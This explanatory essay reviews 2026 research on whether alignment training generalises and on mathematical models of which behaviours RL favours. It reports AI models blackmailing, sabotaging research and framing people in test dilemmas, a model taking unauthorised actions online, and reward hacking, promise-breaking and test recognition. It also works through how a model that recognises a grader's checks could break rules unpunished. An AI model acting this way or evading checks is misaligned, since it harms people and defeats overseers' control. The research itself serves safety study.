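They considered three causes: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have produced it, or the safety training might have left a gap. They settled on the gap, since nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model falls back on what it learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In a similar dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story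 had a name other than Claude.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct in three test dilemmas: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. A *token* is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
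| The same kind, with the model discussing its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, first drafts | 3 million | 19% |
| Advice to users, rewritten to fit Claude's constitution | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, a user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting around a rule, and asks Claude what to do. Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to follow its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on the rewritten advice worked as well on the test as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test.

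The fifth row is the most informative. The users' problems were the same, but the training hardly helped without the rewriting. Practice with ethical subjects was therefore not enough. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from the behaviour alone. However, the rewriting could also have changed other features of the answers, such as their length or tone, and the experiment doesn't rule out that these made the difference.

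The effects of the two kinds of data differed more outside the test. In a broader automated audit, training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misconduct, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike them. Sonnet 4.5 had also become better at recognising tests. Training on thousands of similar dilemmas may be part of the reason, although nobody has shown this.

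Kutasov and colleagues also trained a less finished model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tools to the safety training also helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

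In a reversed form of inoculation, the researchers placed an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved answers during training, and report that this lowered misconduct further. The instruction makes good behaviour less likely, so training has to change the model more. This somewhat supports the more mundane explanation of inoculation prompting.

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. They also can't fully explain some of their results, such as why models learn the constitution better from documents than from chats.

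### Rewarding good traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether RL, the usual source of reward hacking, could also make good behaviour carry over to new situations. They described 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. A language model turned these descriptions into difficult conversations in 12 fields, each with its own marking criteria. In one conversation, an engineer wants to update 620 working warehouse robots before a VIP visit just to make their lights brighter.

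These conversations made up 5% of one model's RL. A comparison model had the same amount of RL without them. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of honesty, cheating, safety and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on three.

Two further experiments tested whether the model improved only because its training conversations resembled the tests. In one, the 5% contained only health conversations, and the researchers left health out of the tests. The model still did better on 17 of 19 tests. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though its training conversations had nothing to do with code. Jagadeesh and colleagues say this kind of transfer surprised them at first. In the other experiment, they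 kept the conversations from all the fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. As with Anthropic's unrewritten advice, the subject of the conversations was not enough. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved its results on seven.

The researchers also tried to undo the training. An instruction to give bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to an instruction to give good advice, so the trait-trained model had not just become less responsive to instructions. The researchers then trained models on bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that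 had no RL. This comparison is weaker evidence for trait training, because ordinary RL might have protected the model equally well.

OpenAI did not release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien tried to replicate the study with their own data and open models in *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026). They succeeded with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. After 100 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, the model did better in fields left out of the training, on other alignment tests and against hostile instructions. The same method had much weaker effects on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

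Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data was not good enough to teach these models much, or that the newer models had less room to improve. If the data was the problem, better data should restore the effect in the same models. If the models had little room to improve, the method mostly gives weaker models what newer ones already have, and its value for future models is doubtful.

### Fixes found by trial and error

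A fix may also carry over even if nobody had a theory behind it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten problems, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and checked the result on several safety benchmarks, then tried to improve on it. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

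This weakens the simple contrast between patches and understanding. The agents searched for higher scores, which is how developers usually find patches, and they started from published research that may have supplied some of the understanding. But they worked only on failures that already had good benchmarks, so their success doesn't show that the same search would find fixes for failures nobody can measure yet.

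### Why Anthropic's own assessment is less hopeful

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is compatible with the positive results, and some of the evidence for it is in Anthropic's own table. Training on plain examples of good behaviour and training on unrewritten advice are both alignment training, and they barely worked. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants to find the ones that did work. They also found that even after training on the constitution, a model gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, which suggests that it had learned part of the material as facts about someone else.

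An average improvement can also leave many failures in place. OpenAI's health-trained model cheated less on impossible coding tasks but still scored far below 1. Success on one test only weakly predicts success on another. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 across many alignment tests, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, so the tests have a little in common.

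Claude models have behaved worse in real use than on the benchmarks. Anthropic has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it has released since Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests. Claude Mythos 5, a later model, still took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Unlike in the fictional dilemmas, the model was carrying out a task rather than protecting itself.

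None of these studies specified in advance which situations a fix would reach, so they do badly on coverage. They do better on design, since a developer can include reasons, vary the data and reward traits instead of single acts. The boldest prediction, based on the idea behind inoculation prompting, was that permission to cheat would stop bad behavior from spreading even while the cheating continued, and this held in Anthropic's models. On limits, nobody has proved that some kinds of training cannot carry over, and the weak results on the two newer models were an empirical finding that no theory had implied.

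Lindsey's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. It now works more on tracing the causes of particular misbehaviour and detecting it in real time from a model's internal activity, though it still studies how training shapes later behaviour. The team changed focus partly because developers may soon learn less from what models write down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

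## Mathematical accounts of which behaviours reward training favours

Stability theory lets an engineer work out whether a small disturbance will grow or die away. Similarly, if a model flatters users in 5% of its answers before RL training, a developer wants to know whether training will make the flattery more or less common. Skalse's theorem doesn't answer this, because it shows only that an agent could exploit almost any proxy. In 2026 several groups tried to calculate which behaviours training spreads, borrowing much of the mathematics from the study of evolution.

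### The Price equation

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) argue that RL can similarly spread a trait in language models that the reward ignores, because the trait tends to occur in answers that score well. They call this *trait hitchhiking*.

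Their main tool is an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a language model, the two generations are the model before and after one training step. Let s be an answer's score for some trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the average score. Let ω be the number of times as likely the answer has become after the step. Then

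ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The first term, *selection*, is the covariance between ω and s. It is positive when answers with the trait gain probability and negative when they lose it. The second term, *transmission*, is an average over cases where the same answer's score changes. It is zero for any trait a reader can see in the answer, since a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits researchers measure inside the model, because training may change how the model represents them.

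The first term comes from subtracting the old average, E[s], from the new one. The new average weights each answer by ω, so it equals E[ωs]. Since ω averages 1, the difference is E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is by definition the covariance of ω and s.

For example, suppose 10 of every 100 answers to a set of sums include a table, and 8 of those 10 are correct, compared with 36 of the other 90. One training step makes each correct answer 1.28 times as likely and each wrong answer 0.78 times as likely. The share of answers with a table becomes

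0.08 × 1.28 + 0.02 × 0.78 = 0.118,

so it rises from 10% to 11.8%, although the reward depended only on correctness. If training kept reweighting answers in this way until all of them were correct, the share would level off at 8 in 44, or 18%. Tables would then have no further advantage, and the covariance would be zero.

### Testing the equation on language models

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on an artificial problem with only 8,192 possible combinations of prompt and answer, so they could calculate everything exactly. The trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when it was negatively correlated.

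They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice sums. Each prompt included a hint from another person, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. The model earned reward only for the correct answer. To measure how much it deferred to hints, they asked it 512 new questions with two different wrong hints each, and compared how often it chose an option when the hint suggested that option and when it didn't.

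They trained three models for each level of accuracy. When the hints were right half the time, one of the three followed almost every wrong hint after training. When the hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three did. Models that saw mostly wrong hints in training, or none, ended with almost no tendency to follow hints. The equation's estimate of the change, averaged over the three runs, was always within 0.016 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the hint completely determines the answer.

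In the third experiment, the trait was the activity of a feature inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which the researchers trained on school mathematics problems. They changed only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so the transmission term was zero. They followed 15 features over 20 steps, choosing features whose activity initially had a positive, negative or near-zero correlation with reward. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98, and the line relating them had a slope of 1.02. A perfect match would give 1 for both.

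These small errors show that the researchers can estimate the Price equation's terms accurately from a sample of answers, which is useful. But the tests couldn't have refuted the equation, because it follows from definitions and so holds for any training step, whatever the reason for the change. The researchers also calculated ω by comparing the model before and after the step, whereas an engineer using Maxwell's condition could work out a governor's roots from its masses and frictions before running it.

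In the hint experiment, three runs with the same settings had different results when the hints were right half the time. The equation accounted for all three results afterwards, but it gave no way to predict which model would start following hints.

### From one step to a whole run

Forecasting a training run requires a further assumption about ω at later steps. The simplest is that each step changes a trait's log-odds by the same amount. Suppose 10% of answers initially have the trait, and each step adds 0.2 to its log-odds. After 20 steps, the log-odds rise from ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2 to 1.8, so 86% of answers have the trait.

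While the trait is rare, the share of answers with it grows roughly as e^(0.2t), as a disturbance does in a machine whose characteristic equation has a root of +0.2. The first step adds about 2 percentage points. The gain per step is largest, about 5 points, when half of the answers have the trait, then shrinks as fewer answers lack it.

Now suppose training consists of ten environments, and the trait increases reward in only one of them and makes no difference in the others. The average push is then 0.02 instead of 0.2.

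| Training steps | Trait that pays in all ten environments | Trait that pays in one of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 12% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 40 | 99.7% | 20% |

Developers have at least one forecasting formula of this general type. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) starts from the model as it is just before RL and calculates which behaviours will spread. Under GRPO, a behaviour's log-weight grows in each batch by

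Δθ = κη × π × Ā,

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far those attempts score above average for their group, and κη is a constant for the training method. The researchers fitted this constant to a single run and compared the predicted gains in reward with the actual gains for several parts of the reward. They report that using both π and Ā predicted changes in behaviour more accurately than looking only at how common each behaviour was before RL.

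The factor π makes a large difference to how quickly rare behaviours spread. With the constant push of 0.2, a trait takes 11 steps to grow from 10% to half of all answers and 23 steps to grow from 1%. If the push is instead proportional to prevalence, as in the Beam formula, and equals 0.2 at 10% prevalence, the same growth takes about 7 steps from 10% and about 50 from 1%. This assumes that the advantage of having the trait stays constant. Developers who want to know whether a rare kind of cheating will take over need to know which rule is more accurate.

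The same report derives that the reward itself should rise at a rate of κη times the standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same problem. The standard deviation is 0.5 if half of the attempts pass and about 0.1 if 1% pass, so learning is about five times slower in the second case. Learning stops once all attempts score the same. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) separately derives a similar growth equation for the probability of a single attempt within a given strategy, with extra terms for the randomness of sampling.

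### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses examples to distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking, which are easy to confuse. The boat that went in circles hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a reward. A model seeks reward without hacking it if it notices that it could store the answers to its tests but decides against it because a grader would probably catch this. The model does what its developers want, but only because it thinks the grader is watching for cheating.

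Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, including Alexander Meinke, introduced *Trait Selection Decomposition* in December 2026. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), the framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, so that people can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. The researchers report checking it on several models and RL pipelines. The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

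Suppose that in each environment, 10% of attempts use a trick that works only there, 1% use reward-seeking (reasoning about what the grader will reward), and the rest do neither. Each training step where an approach earns reward raises its log-odds, relative to doing neither, by 0.2. A developer has 20 steps and can use them all on one environment or use two on each of ten. Reward-seeking gains from all 20 steps either way, but with ten environments, each trick gains only from the two steps in its own environment.

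| Approach | Start | After 20 steps in one environment | After 2 steps in each of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local trick | 10% | 79% | 9% |
| Reward-seeking | 1% | 8% | 34% |
| Neither | 89% | 13% | 56% |

The result depends on how well reward-seeking transfers between environments. If a training step in one environment strengthens reward-seeking only half as much in the others, reward-seeking ends at 8% in the varied training, no higher than with a single environment.

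*Physics of RL* studies a more detailed toy model, in which each approach also has its own level of skill that improves with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it works better from the start or improves fast enough to catch up. With more environments, practice in one carries over to others. If reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills, training on enough environments makes it dominate even when it starts out very rare. The number of environments needed follows a nearly straight line against the starting rate on logarithmic scales, so if a tenfold lower starting rate required three times as many environments, a hundredfold lower rate would require about nine times as many.

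The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. For example, it assumes that each attempt either seeks reward or doesn't, and that a model that gets better at a task without thinking about the grader gets no better at it when it does think about the grader. The post says existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult to analyse. It proposes building small models in which researchers can set the skill gap and the transfer, and checking whether reward-seeking spreads as the equations imply.

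A reader of the post raised the more basic problem that arithmetic also works in many environments, and it isn't reward-seeking. Variety should help any strategy that works widely, including honestly trying to do the task. This fits the experiments in which varied training helped good behaviour carry over to new situations. Reward-seeking has an extra advantage only where the grader rewards something other than honest work, or where thinking about the grader helps the model find out what counts as success.

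The argument doesn't favour reward-seeking over other selfish motives either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people expect reward-seeking because it is a simple goal and produces rewarded behaviour without unnecessary reasoning, but that various other motives share both properties. An AI with one of these other motives could behave differently from a reward-seeker once training ends.

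### When the starting point decides

Some behaviours earn exactly the same reward. For example, one model may write good code to help the user, and another to get a high score. If training reinforces both motives equally, the ratio between them stays the same. In toy models by the research group Geodesic, the ratio instead shifts further towards the more common motive.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* assumes, like the Beam formula, that training reinforces an action in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Two equally good actions have the same advantage, but the model samples the more likely one more often, so training reinforces it more. Geodesic proves that the ratio of the more likely action's probability to the other's keeps growing as long as some worse action remains possible.

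In another of Geodesic's examples, the model can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while a hack always works. If both approaches start out equally likely, training favours the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest approach first, but further training slowly replaces it with the hack, because the hack earns more reward. A developer who stopped training early might conclude that it was safe.

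Chance also matters because real training uses a limited number of attempts at each step. Runs with the same starting point can settle on different actions if one action happens to come up more often in the first few steps. This may be why models with the same training settings diverged in the hint experiment. Geodesic says its toy models "definitely aren't proof" that language models behave like this.

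### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The mathematics is hard to test on reward-seeking because a model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is a high score behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helping. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

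Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, for example, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task. If the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the difference measures reward-seeking. The researchers used training rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

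They applied this to *checkpoints* (copies saved at different stages of training) of a version of OpenAI's o3 that had RL for capabilities but no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
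|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The late checkpoint also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents. The documents about an honest grader therefore caused nearly all of the gap, which suggests that the model could behave honestly when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

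Any document about honesty might make a model more honest, so Højmark and colleagues also used neutral preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers as training went on. The preference changed comparatively little when the documents contrasted two parties that were not graders. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, although the strength of the trend towards the grader varied between tests.

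A separate comparison used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. Beliefs about the grader changed this version's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, and the ordinary version's by 33.

Højmark and colleagues point out a weakness in their method. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred. A model that is good enough at seeking reward may hide that it is doing so.

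The o3 results support the idea that RL can increase reward-seeking. They don't test whether a variety of environments causes the increase, because the researchers compared stages of one run and did not vary the number of environments. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its RL with automatic graders, but did not find the effect.

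The failed replication with Olmo 3 shows that RL with automatic graders doesn't always measurably increase reward-seeking. The o3 result could still be correct, since o3 is a different model with different training. The theory would explain the difference if Olmo's training was too short or too uniform, but this would count as a success for the theory only if someone had used it to predict numbers for both models beforehand.

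### Rules that graders enforce imperfectly

The same reasoning applies to a rule that a grader enforces only some of the time. Suppose breaking the rule earns a model an extra reward g, the grader checks a fraction c of attempts, and a model that is caught loses a penalty L. If the model can't tell which attempts the grader will check, breaking the rule changes its average reward by

g − cL.

If breaking a rule gains a reward of g = 0.2 but has a c = 10% chance of incurring a penalty of L = 1, it gains 0.1 on average, so training favours it. Raising the penalty to 3 makes this an average loss of 0.1, so training favours obedience.

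This works only while the model can't predict the checks. If it can recognise them perfectly, it can obey the rule in the 10% of attempts that the grader checks and break it in the other 90%. It then gains 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on average and never incurs the penalty, however large. A higher penalty discourages models that break the rule indiscriminately, but it doesn't reduce the gain from recognising checks. Developers would do better to make checks hard to recognise, check more often, or remove whatever lets the model gain by breaking the rule.

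These are averages over many attempts, and they describe which behaviour training favours once a model tries it. If a model never tries to tell checked tasks from unchecked ones, training cannot reinforce that behaviour.

### Accounting and forecasting

Philosophers of biology have long discussed what the Price equation can explain. Mann's *The Price Equation Since Price* notes that people usually treat it as a description of how a trait's average changes. Soubki and colleagues likewise call it an accounting mechanism and say that forecasts need a further assumption linking one step to the next. The equation covers every training step that doesn't introduce a previously impossible answer, because it assumes almost nothing about why answers become more or less likely.

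The Beam formula makes a stronger claim about a narrower class of cases, since it uses measurements taken before RL to predict what RL will do. Its predictions can be tested, which is a strength, but its constant comes from a single run and is specific to one training recipe. Soubki and colleagues also report one result of this kind. Features whose activity correlated positively with reward at the start of training generally became more active, and those with a negative correlation generally became less active. The starting correlation predicted the direction of the change but not its size, and all 15 features levelled off after about 3 to 5 steps while the model kept improving at mathematics.

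The boldest prediction here is that variety in training environments favours reward-seeking. None of these studies has tested it directly by training the same language model with different numbers of environments.

Developers can use the equations to decide what to measure. Before and during training, they can check whether an unwanted trait correlates with high reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting λs from the reward, where s is the trait's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example with the tables, answers with a table are right 80% of the time and the others 40%, so any λ above 0.4 would remove the advantage of using a table at the start of training. But the developer needs a detector that catches the whole trait, because Ward and colleagues found that penalties based on a partial detector can train a model to cheat in ways the detector misses.

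*PRICE-RL* uses the two terms more directly, to train models that design biological sequences. It divides each update into a part that reweights designs the model already produces and a part that moves the model towards new ones. A controller adjusts the balance between them using the current error and the accumulated error. Governor designers used the same method to remove a permanent error in speed. The balance also serves as a warning sign of reward hacking.

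The limits are clearer for selection than for RL as a whole. Reweighting can't spread a trait that no answer has, and a trait that has no covariance with ω doesn't spread by selection. The most important limit is that if two motives produce the same behaviour throughout training, a reward that depends only on behaviour can't favour one over the other, however accurate it is. An observer trying to infer a goal faced the same difficulty with Kalman's controllers and the delivery driver. To favour one motive, the developer has to change which is more common before RL begins, or find situations where the two lead to different behaviour.
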